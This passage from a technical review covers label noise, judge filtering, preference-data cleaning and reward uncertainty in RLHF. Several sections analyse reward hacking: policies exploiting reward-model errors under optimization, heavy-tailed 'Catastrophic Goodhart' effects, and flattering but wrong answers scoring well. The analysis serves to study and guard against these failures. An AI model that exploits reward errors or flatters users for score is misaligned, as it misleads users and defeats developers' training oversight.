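The earlier rule for random flips, that a label with noise rate ε is worth $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean labels, gives a first estimate of when to label new items and when to repeat labels. At an accuracy of 0.7, three labels on one item are worth 0.32 clean labels, while one label on each of three items is worth 0.48. New items are therefore better if they cost nothing to obtain. If obtaining an item costs about as much as labeling it, the two plans are equally good, and if it costs more, repeated labels are better. At an accuracy of 0.9, the plans are equally good when obtaining an item costs about as much as four labels.

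This rule assumes that the learning method makes full use of noisy labels. Sheng and colleagues used decision trees, which may not do so, and found that repeated labels sometimes won even when new items were free. On a mushroom dataset, relabeling 100 examples beat adding new ones when labels were 60% accurate, but adding new ones was better with 50 examples and 80% accuracy. They attribute the difference to new examples helping less once the learning curve flattens. When an item cost three times as much as a label and labels were 60% accurate, buying five labels per item beat single labels on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the other.

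Sheng and colleagues also tested ways to choose which items to relabel. Choosing the items with the most mixed votes worked badly. If raters are 60% accurate, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative votes is almost certainly positive, but this method would relabel it before an item with only three votes, all positive, which has a 23% chance of being negative. The best method combined the uncertainty left by the votes with the uncertainty of a model's predictions. Its average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when labels were spread evenly across items. The experiments used simulated raters who were equally accurate and made independent errors, and all items were equally difficult.

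For evaluation, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove in *Don't Label Twice* that one label per item is the best way to find out which of two binary classifiers is more accurate, if the budget is large enough. If labels are correct with probability $q$, the expected gap between the classifiers' test scores is $2q-1$ times the true gap. A majority vote of three labels enlarges this gap by a factor of $1+2q(1-q)$, which is at most 1.5. Testing on three times as many items instead reduces the random variation in the measured gap by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it always helps more. This comparison is only the intuition, and the full proof uses the theory of rare events. For small budgets, a numerical search over nearly five billion settings found no exception.

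The result requires raters to do better than chance on every item. Even then, repeated labels can be better if unlabeled items are expensive, or if the developer needs a classifier's exact accuracy rather than a ranking. They can also help when raters make more errors on the items that only the better classifier gets right. This could happen if the worse classifier had trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels.

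Training has no such general rule. Dorner and Hardt cite evidence that, with realistic noise, new items help more than repeated labels when fine-tuning language models. A developer that already has several labels per item must also decide whether to merge them. *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* (Cheng and Duchi, 2025) describes separate labels as more efficient if the model can represent all the uncertainty in them, and merged labels as more robust if it can't. For preference data, a language model can generate new pairs cheaply, which favors more pairs with one label each. Prompts that specialists have to write are a likely exception.

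A developer can also choose between cheap, inaccurate labels and expensive, accurate ones. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced them at $0.10 and $1 and fine-tuned models on five classification tasks. The best choice was to buy only cheap labels with budgets up to $64, a mixture from $256 to $1,024, and only accurate labels above that. The dollar amounts depend on the assumed prices, but the shift toward accurate labels matches the threshold table, in which quality matters more as the amount of data grows.

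### How accurate the judge must be

Developers increasingly filter answers that a model wrote, with another model or a person as the judge. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, analyze a case with two possible labels, in which the generator (the model that supplies the labels) is wrong with probability $p$. The judge keeps correct labels with probability $\phi$ and wrong ones with probability $\psi$. With unlimited data, a classifier trained on the remaining items becomes perfectly accurate if $p$ is below

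$$p_\star = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if $p$ is above it. The condition amounts to most of the kept labels being correct. For the filter that keeps 80% of good items and 20% of bad ones, $p_\star$ is 0.8. It would therefore rescue a pool in which 70% of labels are wrong, even though 37% of the labels it keeps are still wrong.

This low bar applies only if the judge's errors don't vary with the item's content. If the judge keeps 80% of correct labels and 60% of wrong ones on one topic, $p_\star$ for that topic is 0.57. If 70% of the topic's labels are wrong, most of the labels the judge keeps will be wrong too. The filter can therefore pass the test overall while the model learns wrong answers on that topic. Precision just above one half is also of little use when data is limited, because the small surplus of correct labels can't outweigh random variation.

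Feng and colleagues' first experiment shows how much a good judge could help. They trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, a standard property of a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers for each matrix. At least one candidate was within 1% of the truth for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. A good judge has to separate the particular generator's good outputs from its bad ones, and a more capable model isn't always better at this. When Llama-2 wrote news summaries, selecting them with the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than having Llama-2 select its own.

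Repeated filtering gives a judge's systematic errors more influence. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which a model generates data, a judge accepts or rejects each item, and the model retrains on the accepted items. In the paper's linear model, the judge has an estimate of the truth and accepts data within some tolerance of that estimate. A single round of filtering reduces random error but can introduce the judge's bias. Over many rounds, the model converges to the judge's estimate, and the judge's strictness affects only how fast this happens.

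Suppose the true value is 10 and the judge estimates it as 11. A model that starts at 14 improves as it approaches 11, while one that starts at 10.3 gets worse. Early gains can therefore be real and still reverse. Yi and colleagues tested retraining on filtered samples with a generator of handwritten digits, initially trained on 500 real images. After 40 rounds, its digits were clearer than at the start. Without the filter, they became much worse. The starting model was poor, so even a biased judge could improve it substantially.

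### When less data is better

A judge can also select training examples by difficulty. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, analyze classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. A generator labels the examples, and a judge calls an example hard if it is close to its own boundary and easy if it is far away. In their model, an error rate corresponds to the angle between a classifier's boundary and the true one, so a generator that mislabels 10% of examples has a boundary tilted by 18 degrees.

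Their theorem compares ways of keeping a fixed share of the examples when data are plentiful and the judge is nearly perfect. It is best to keep the hardest examples if the generator is also nearly perfect, and the easiest if the generator is poor. Hard examples locate the boundary most precisely, but a poor generator mislabels them most often. With a tilt of 18 degrees, the label is wrong half the time for an example on the true boundary, 6% of the time for one half a standard deviation away, and 0.1% of the time for one a full standard deviation away.

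In simulations, keeping only hard examples lowered the error when data were plentiful and the generator was strong, but using everything was best when data were scarce or the generator was poor. The only other selection tested was random, so the simulations don't show whether keeping easy examples would have helped with a poor generator. The reported settings for the strong generator also can't all be right, because they make the generator and the judge both identical to the truth but place them 60 degrees apart.

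An experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, fits the theory better. A vision model labeled images and then selected which of its own labels to train on. Keeping easy examples worked better when the model had first learned from 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had first learned from 1.2 million. In the second case, the result was close to that of training on the true labels.

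Dohmatob and colleagues also use the theory to explain conflicting results on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The figures come from earlier studies that fine-tuned language models on worked solutions:

| Training examples | Score on all AIME 2024 problems | Score on hard AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 56.7% (selected from 59,000) | 28.4% |
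| 10,000 | – | 52.1% |
| 59,000 | 53.3% | – |
| 114,000 | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1,000,000 | – | 64.9% |

On this account, the starting model is a strong generator for most problems, so a small set of hard examples is enough, but it is a weak generator for the hardest problems and needs more data there. The evidence is thin. On AIME, which has 30 problems a year, training on 1,000 selected examples beat training on the full 59,000 by a single problem. The score on hard problems is also lower with 114,000 examples than with 10,000, though these come from different datasets. The selected set may still do well on average but worse on the hardest problems, so a developer should test both.

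### Cleaning preference data

Yeh and colleagues used their committee of eight reward models to clean HH-RLHF. Their method, source-aware cleaning, reverses every label that all eight models disagreed with, because clear mistakes were the most common problem among these labels. It also removes harmlessness pairs when only one to three models agreed with the label, because both answers in these pairs were often bad. It keeps everything else, including pairs on which people's tastes differ. Based on the reported shares, the method reverses about 7% of the dataset and removes about 8%.

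They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the original and the cleaned data. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o judged the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as the one trained on the original data 77% of the time, a higher rate than any of ten other cleaning methods achieved. With three other training methods, the rate was 71% to 73%. These rates count ties as successes, and with 100 prompts the 77% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The cleaned-data model also predicted 83% of test preferences correctly, compared with 72% for the original-data model. But each model was tested on its own version of the test set, and cleaning makes labels easier to predict even if it doesn't make them more accurate.

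A filter that finds some labeling errors may still not be worth using. In results from 2024, with 10% of labels flipped, the reliability-weighting method RW-DPO flagged 31% of the flipped pairs and 11% of the correct ones. Discarding every flagged pair would reduce the noise rate from 10% to 7.9% but shrink the dataset by 13%. By the rule for random flips, 100,000 pairs would be worth 64,000 clean ones before this filtering and about 62,000 after it, so the filter would do slightly more harm than good.

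Committees of reward models are also least certain about close pairs, where wrong labels did the most damage in Wu's 2026 experiments. Source-aware cleaning leaves most of these pairs unchanged, which avoids adding new errors but keeps the existing ones.

### What filters discard by mistake

A filter's errors often fall more heavily on some kinds of items than on others. Suppose 10% of the good items in a pool are in a rare dialect, and a filter keeps only 40% of them but 80% of the other good items. The dialect's share of the remaining good items falls to 5.3%. A second filter with the same rates reduces it to 2.7%, even if its errors on individual items are independent of the first filter's. Overall precision rises at each step, so the developer would see an improvement.

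Filtering can remove hard items for a similar reason. A correct answer to a difficult question looks wrong to a judge that can't solve it, and fewer raters agree on it. If a developer removes every item with a disputed label, the remaining data will overrepresent easy questions. Keeping only items that a judge finds hard risks overrepresenting mislabeled items, because they also look hard.

A committee that shares the majority's taste can mistake minority tastes for errors. Among the labels that all eight models and most re-raters opposed, Yeh and colleagues traced 18% to subjective questions or to different standards for a good answer. Their method reverses these labels too, which records preferences the original raters didn't have, whereas removing the labels would only lose the raters' preferences. Yeh and colleagues keep pairs with divided support, which limits this damage, and argue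 that doing so preserves the data's diversity. Repeated selection makes the problem worse. Yi and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work in which a model that retrains on the outputs people prefer eventually produces only the highest-scoring kind.

Inspecting a random sample of rejected items takes little work. The first filter in this section rejects 620 items, of which 60 are good. A sample of 200 rejected items would contain about 19 good ones, perhaps enough for the developer to notice if many come from one topic or group. The developer could then lower the threshold for that group or have people label its items. Yeh and colleagues suggest asking raters to recheck labels that every reward model opposes and assigning more raters to pairs on which the models disagree. They also suggest letting raters mark both answers as bad, so that developers don't need a later filter to estimate which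 pairs had no good answer.

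## Rules for setting a reward from an uncertain estimate

A filter only has to keep or discard each item, but training a policy requires a score for every answer, even when the developer knows little about the answer's quality. In this section, "reward" means this score.

### Shrinkage

Suppose the true qualities of answers to some kind of prompt average 5, with a variance of 1, and each rating adds a random error with a variance of 4. One answer gets a single rating of 9. An answer that is truly worth 9 would be extremely rare, while ratings that miss by a few points are common, so this answer is probably only a little better than average. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate of its quality is

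$$\hat q = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/n}\,(\bar x - m)$$

where $m$ is the average quality before anyone rates the answer (the prior mean), $\tau^2$ is the variance of true quality, $s^2$ is the variance of one rating's error, and $\bar x$ is the average of the answer's $n$ ratings. With one rating, the fraction is 1/5, so a 9 supports an estimate of only 5.8. Twenty ratings reduce the error variance to 0.2 and raise the fraction to 0.83, so an average of 8.5 supports an estimate of 7.9. The answer with the lower average rating is probably better by about two points.

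Moving an estimate toward the average in this way is called shrinkage. Shrinkage disappears as $n$ grows, but the compression that random label flips cause remains however many labels a developer collects.

A developer can estimate all three inputs from ratings. The overall average gives $m$, the variance among repeated ratings of the same answer gives $s^2$, and subtracting $s^2$ from the total variance of single ratings gives $\tau^2$. The estimate for an answer also depends on which group of answers the developer averages to get $m$. A single rating of 9 gives an estimate of 7.4 if the answer came from a model whose answers average 7, but only 4.2 if that model's answers average 3. An unusually good answer from a weak model therefore gets too low a reward.

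Shrinkage changes the order of the answers only if some scores are noisier than others. If all the scores are equally noisy, it multiplies every reward gap by the same factor. A factor of 0.2 gives the same best policy as making the KL penalty β five times as large, so a developer who has tuned β may already have allowed for uniform noise.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose ratings have no upper limit, and the developer collects one rating for each of several answers and picks the highest-rated answer.

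| Answers to choose from | Highest rating, on average | True quality of that answer | True quality of the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.2 | 6.4 | 8.2 |

Each rating is unbiased, but the highest one usually has a large positive error. The winning answer therefore tends to be worth less than its rating, and the average gap grows with the number of answers. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Shrinkage lowers the average winning score from 10.6 to 6.1, which is the winning answer's average true value. It doesn't change which answer wins here, because all the ratings are equally noisy.

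Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the same reasoning to reward models. If the proxy reward $\hat X$ is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed, then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(\hat x - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

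When the average error is zero, this is the shrinkage formula for one rating. Under these assumptions, selecting for a higher proxy reward always raises true reward, but by less than the proxy rises (a fifth as much in the example). In the experiments, however, true reward eventually fell.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score. Every label matched the gold model's scores, so the proxies' errors came from limited data and model size rather than careless rating.

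The gold score rose at first, then fell as the proxy score kept rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning, these formulas fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy model. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the best-of-N score peaks at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. The gain is 1.25 at that point and would fall back to zero at $d = 5$.

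Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They expect the second formula to fail near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more labels improved the results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty only made the policy stop earlier, without improving the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

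Independent normal errors can't explain the fall in the gold score, since the formula for them predicts a steady rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Fresh labels on the policy's new answers should reduce the problem. In a simplified calculation, splitting the same total $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b'd\log k$ to the gold score but doesn't remove the loss from random error.

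### How the tail of the error matters

Another possible explanation is the shape of the error distribution. The distribution is light-tailed if the probability of a very large error falls at least exponentially with the error's size, as in a bell curve. It is heavy-tailed if the probability falls more slowly, as in a power law, where errors ten times as large might be a thousand times rarer.

When a reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, optimizing the reward still raises true quality, but much of the increase in reward can be error. Suppose true quality and error are both normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 4. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β reweights answers by $e^{r/\beta}$, where r is the proxy reward. This raises average quality by 1/β and average error by 4/β. When β is 0.5, the proxy reward rises by 10 points, but true quality rises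 by only 2. Halving β doubles both increases.

With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain reward at almost no KL cost, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove. Suppose a policy raises its average reward by 1 to 1.5 points by sometimes giving answers whose error exceeds a threshold $t$. It needs to give such answers with a probability of about $1/t$. The table compares the KL divergence this requires when the starting model exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$ (light-tailed) and $1/t^3$ (heavy-tailed):

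| Threshold t | Share of answers above it after training | KL divergence, light tail | KL divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.01 |

In the last row, 999 answers in 1,000 come from the same distribution as before, so true quality has hardly changed. With the heavy tail, the policy could gain 10 or 100 points by raising the threshold further. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the policy stays very close to its starting point.

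Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring random token sequences and, for one of them, answers from a Llama model. The rewards looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random tokens. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores. Producing the best of these in 1% of cases would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs.

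A bounded reward would rule out this failure but can create another. In their example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. They also point out that other policies have high rewards too, so training might not find the ones in their proof.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* takes its name from Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the same issue for plain selection, which keeps only the items with the highest scores. It distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further selection becomes useless, from a strong form, in which further selection does harm. When true quality lies between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak form, and average quality levels off. Power-law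 errors produce the strong form, and average quality rises at first, then falls back to its level without selection.

The harm arises because, when errors follow a power law, answers that need a larger error to reach a high threshold exceed it by more, on average, when they do reach it. Suppose the threshold is 3 and the error's density falls as $x^{-3.5}$. A worthless answer needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and the worthless answers that pass score 5 on average. A perfect answer needs an error of only 2, and the perfect answers that pass score 4.3 on average. Raising the threshold therefore removes a larger share of the passing perfect answers than of the passing worthless ones.

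El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for this case puts the smallest share of items that one can safely select at $\sqrt{1/\rho^2 - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. The smallest safe share is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These limits would rule out most uses of best-of-N, but they assume that quality is bounded while errors are not. In a simulation where quality also followed a power law, with a thinner tail than the error's, selection became harmful only at about one item in four million. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores are the most trustworthy.

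### Errors that go with low quality

Most of these results assume that errors are independent of quality, but this assumption fails when an answer scores well because it is flattering, even though it is wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every quality level, but has a heavier tail for worse answers. Selecting for ever higher scores then makes the average quality of the selected answers fall without limit.

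Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. For normally distributed quality and error, the average quality of items scoring above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2c}\; m$$

where $G$ is quality, $\xi$ is the error and $c$ is their covariance. They call this case benign because quality keeps rising with the threshold, even though score and quality become nearly uncorrelated among the selected items. But they assume that quality varies more than the error does, which isn't true of the single ratings in the shrinkage example. There the variances are 1 and 4, and the numerator becomes negative if the correlation between quality and error is below −0.5. At −0.75, each extra point of score lowers expected quality by a quarter of a point. Selection can therefore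 do harm even when all the tails are light.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also give a heavy-tailed example in which large errors occur mainly on poor items. Quality averages 1 before selection and can't fall below 0. If the error's tail probability falls as the square of its size, selecting items that score above 10 leaves an average quality of about 0.01. If it falls as the cube, the average is about 0.001. The lighter tail lowers quality more here because it makes a large error even stronger evidence of a poor item.

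Kwa and colleagues also consider errors that are unbiased and light-tailed but occur only on answers whose true quality is within one standard deviation of the average. True quality then stops improving under heavy selection. (They say it levels off at the average, but selection with normally distributed errors still favors the best answers in that range, so the limit should be one standard deviation above the average.) They suspect that dependence between error and quality explains the curves of Gao and colleagues, because open reward models appear light-tailed. If so, a developer needs to know which kinds of answers a reward model overrates as well as how large its errors can get.

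### The posterior mean and a guard against error

A developer can describe an answer's reward with a posterior, the distribution of plausible values given the data. In the shrinkage example, the posterior has a mean of 5.8 and a variance of 0.8 for the answer with one rating, and a mean of 7.9 and a variance of 0.17 for the answer with twenty.

If the goal is the highest average quality, only each answer's mean quality matters. A policy's average quality is the sum, over all answers, of each answer's probability times its quality. Averaging this sum over the posterior replaces each quality with its mean, and the KL penalty doesn't depend on the reward. Using the mean as the reward is risk-neutral, since it treats a guaranteed reward of 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2 as equally good.

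Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object to maximizing estimated rewards. They compare two answers, the first with a slightly higher estimated reward but much more uncertainty, and argue that choosing the second is more reasonable. If the estimates are posterior means, the first answer is still better on average, so preferring the second requires risk aversion. But standard reward models and DPO fit the labels without shrinking each estimate according to its uncertainty. Shrinking the estimates could reverse the order of the two answers even without risk aversion, as it did for the ratings of 9 and 8.5.

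A developer might also doubt the posterior itself. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, express this doubt as a game against an adversary. The adversary replaces the posterior $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total it can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}$$

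To solve this, define a distribution $Q^*$ proportional to $p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which gives extra weight to low rewards. Substituting it into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for any $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Only the first term on the right depends on $Q$. It can't be negative and is zero when $Q$ equals $Q^*$, so the effective reward is

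$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is a pessimistic rule, because the result is never above the posterior mean. When β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and the rule returns the mean. As β approaches 0, the adversary can do as it likes and the rule returns the lowest possible reward. In between, the formula expands to

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

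where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the posterior mean and variance, and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the posterior is. For a normal posterior, the series stops after the variance term. With a β of 0.5, the answer with one rating gets 5.8 − 0.8, or 5.0, and the answer with twenty gets 7.75. An unrated answer has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, so it gets 4.0.

Hahami and colleagues use the β from the policy's KL penalty for the adversary's penalty as well, so there is no extra parameter to tune. They admit that the two values could differ. The policy's β controls how far the policy moves from its starting point, while the adversary's reflects how much the developer distrusts the posterior, and no argument in the paper requires them to match.

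A penalty for uncertainty changes the best policy only if it differs between answers to the same prompt. If every answer to a prompt is equally uncertain, they all lose the same amount of reward.

### Reward-model ensembles

An ordinary reward model returns one number and no posterior. The usual substitute for a posterior is an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or training data. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The formula of Hahami and colleagues gives the mean and the minimum as limits. When the posterior is normal, it gives the mean minus 1/(2β) times the variance.

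Posteriors can be far from normal. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a reward of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2, and the variance is 2.84 if we divide the sum of squared deviations by nine, as Hahami and colleagues do.

| β | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.42 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.22 | 1.78 |
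| 0.25 | −1.60 | −4.49 | 1.94 |

When β is 1, the exact rule puts 93% of the weight on the two low scores, and the variance rule isn't pessimistic enough. When β is less than 0.44, the variance rule returns a reward below all ten scores, which no distribution over those scores could justify. For example, when β is 0.25 it returns −4.49, although no model scored the answer below −2.

These differences can change which answer the policy prefers. Suppose the only alternative to the disputed answer gets 0 from all ten models, and the policy starts by giving each answer half the time. With a β of 1, the policy gives the disputed answer 77% of the time after training on the mean, and 39% of the time after training on the exact pessimistic rule. With a β of 0.25, the two figures are 99% and 0.2%.

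Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of a posterior. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a relative error of 71% for five models and 47% for ten. A developer could at least prevent the worst failure by never letting the reward fall below the lowest score in the ensemble.

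Bradley–Terry rewards also have no fixed zero point, which can distort the worst-case rule. Suppose one model scores two answers 1 and 0, and another scores them 4 and 5. The minimums are 1 and 0, so the rule uses only the first model's scores, even though the second model ranks the answers the other way. If the developer first subtracts each model's average for the prompt, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5 for the first model and −0.5 and 0.5 for the second. Both minimums are then −0.5, which correctly reflects the models' disagreement about which answer is better.

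### Errors that the members share

Hahami and colleagues report that Coste and colleagues found that the two pessimistic rules reduced the exploitation of reward-model errors. Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions in 2024 for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, but warned that an ensemble's members can fail in the same way. They also found that taking the minimum can do worse than taking the mean when an ensemble is small or its members' errors are correlated.

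Correlation explains much of this. Suppose each of ten models has an error variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The spread among their scores has an expected variance of 1 − ρ, but, as with correlated raters, the variance of the average's error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/10:

| Correlation between errors | Variance among the models' scores | Actual error variance of their average |
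|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.82 |

When errors are independent, the variance rule penalizes the average ten times as much as its error warrants. When their correlation is 0.8, the penalty is a quarter of what it should be. A multiplier tuned by experiment can correct for the average correlation, which may be why tuned versions work, but not for differences in correlation from one answer to another.

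The correlation is probably highest for systematic errors. If raters favor answers that agree with the user, for example, all the members overrate those answers, and pessimism based on disagreement doesn't lower the inflated reward. Training each member on separate data doesn't help when all the data has the same bias.

### Tests of pessimism from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods also apply pessimism without a standard ensemble of reward models. PEPO, by Barla and colleagues, builds pessimism into DPO. It splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a separate policy on each, using small add-on sets of parameters to limit the computing resources needed. To combine the policies, it puts their probabilities on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each answer, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

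Suppose, leaving out the adjustment, that three members give answer A probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. They give answer B 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6, and answer C 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The minimums are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and dividing them by their sum gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Simple averaging would have given A 0.37, even though one member gives it only 0.1. To sample from this policy, PEPO draws an answer from one member and keeps it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. It keeps half of the draws in this example, and sampling takes longer the more the members disagree.

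Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, whereas ordinary DPO needs data that cover the answers of every possible policy. The proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and answers. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required the probability that the data's source would produce each answer, which a developer can't find out when the answers come from a proprietary model such as GPT-4. Barla and colleagues report that PEPO consistently beat DPO on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also performed well on one with 34 billion. Each member is trained on only part of the data, however, which makes it noisier.

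Liu, Lu and Sun, whose reward model allows for differences in rater reliability, apply pessimism to best-of-N by choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence bound instead of the highest estimated reward. If one answer has an estimate of 1.5 with a margin of 1.2, and another has 1.2 with a margin of 0.3, the bounds are 0.3 and 0.9, so they choose the second answer. They prove that the expected shortfall from the best possible choice falls as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ preference pairs, so four times as much data halves the shortfall. They also report better results than standard best-of-N across various settings. This method also doesn't correct a bias that the raters share.

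*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a penalty without relying on disagreement. Its reward model compresses each answer into a short list of numbers, keeping what helps predict preferences and discarding the rest. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify answers that exploited the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, these answers were outliers in the compressed space, far from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. During training, the researchers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with this distance, which they prove is equivalent to a form of pessimism.

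A distance penalty could catch an error that a whole ensemble shares if the overrated answers look unusual. It could also penalize a good answer because the starting model would never have written it. Miao and colleagues count an answer as an outlier if a distance that large would occur less than 1% of the time among the starting model's answers, and they use the share of outliers as a warning sign during training. If the test's bell-curve assumption holds, about one ordinary answer in 100 will be flagged, so a rise in the share is more informative than any single flag.

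### Optimism when choosing what to label

Reversing two signs in the pessimistic formula gives $\beta \log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, an optimistic reward that is never below the mean. It would be risky to use for training a policy that gets no further feedback, but it makes sense for choosing which answers to have people judge next.

Suppose one answer has many ratings, with an estimate of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, while the answer with a single rating of 9 has an estimate of 5.8 and a standard deviation of 0.89. The first answer ranks higher by the mean, and also under a pessimistic rule that subtracts one standard deviation (5.8 versus 4.9). The second ranks higher under an optimistic rule that adds one (6.7 versus 6.2). The second answer has a 41% chance of being better, and another label for it could easily change the developer's choice, while one more label for the first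 almost certainly wouldn't. If the second answer turns out to be bad, the developer has used only one comparison on it.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyze training in which new labels arrive every round. Their algorithm draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, gets a preference label, and refits the reward. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward and uses the result to compute the next policy. They prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $\log T$, so going from a thousand rounds to a million only about doubles the bound. The proof assumes that the true reward is one of a finite set of candidates. The bonus also takes a lot of computation, and Wu and colleagues propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

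A developer can combine the rules by using optimism to decide what to label and the mean or a pessimistic reward to train the model it releases. But new labels correct a reward only if the people giving them don't share its error, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows.

### Choosing between risk-neutral and pessimistic rewards

One argument for risk-neutral rewards is that a chatbot answers millions of questions, so independent mistakes average out and the total depends on the average reward. If the posterior is right, the disputed answer in the ensemble example has an expected reward of 1.2, so replacing it with a safe answer worth 0 loses 1.2 points on average. Using posterior means as rewards also removes the optimizer's curse without any further penalty.

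Like filters, pessimism can put good answers in a rare dialect at a disadvantage. Pessimism does this because few preference pairs cover those answers. The policy then gives such answers less often, so data on them stay scarce if the developer takes its next comparisons from the policy's answers.

Defenders of pessimism can accept most of this but deny that the posterior is right. The posterior describes typical answers, but training searches for the highest-reward answers, which include those the reward model overrates most. The mistakes also aren't independent, because a policy that learns to exploit one error will repeat it for thousands of users. Some mistakes, such as a wrong drug dose, do much more harm than an ordinary good answer does good, though a developer could address this directly by giving such mistakes a much lower reward.

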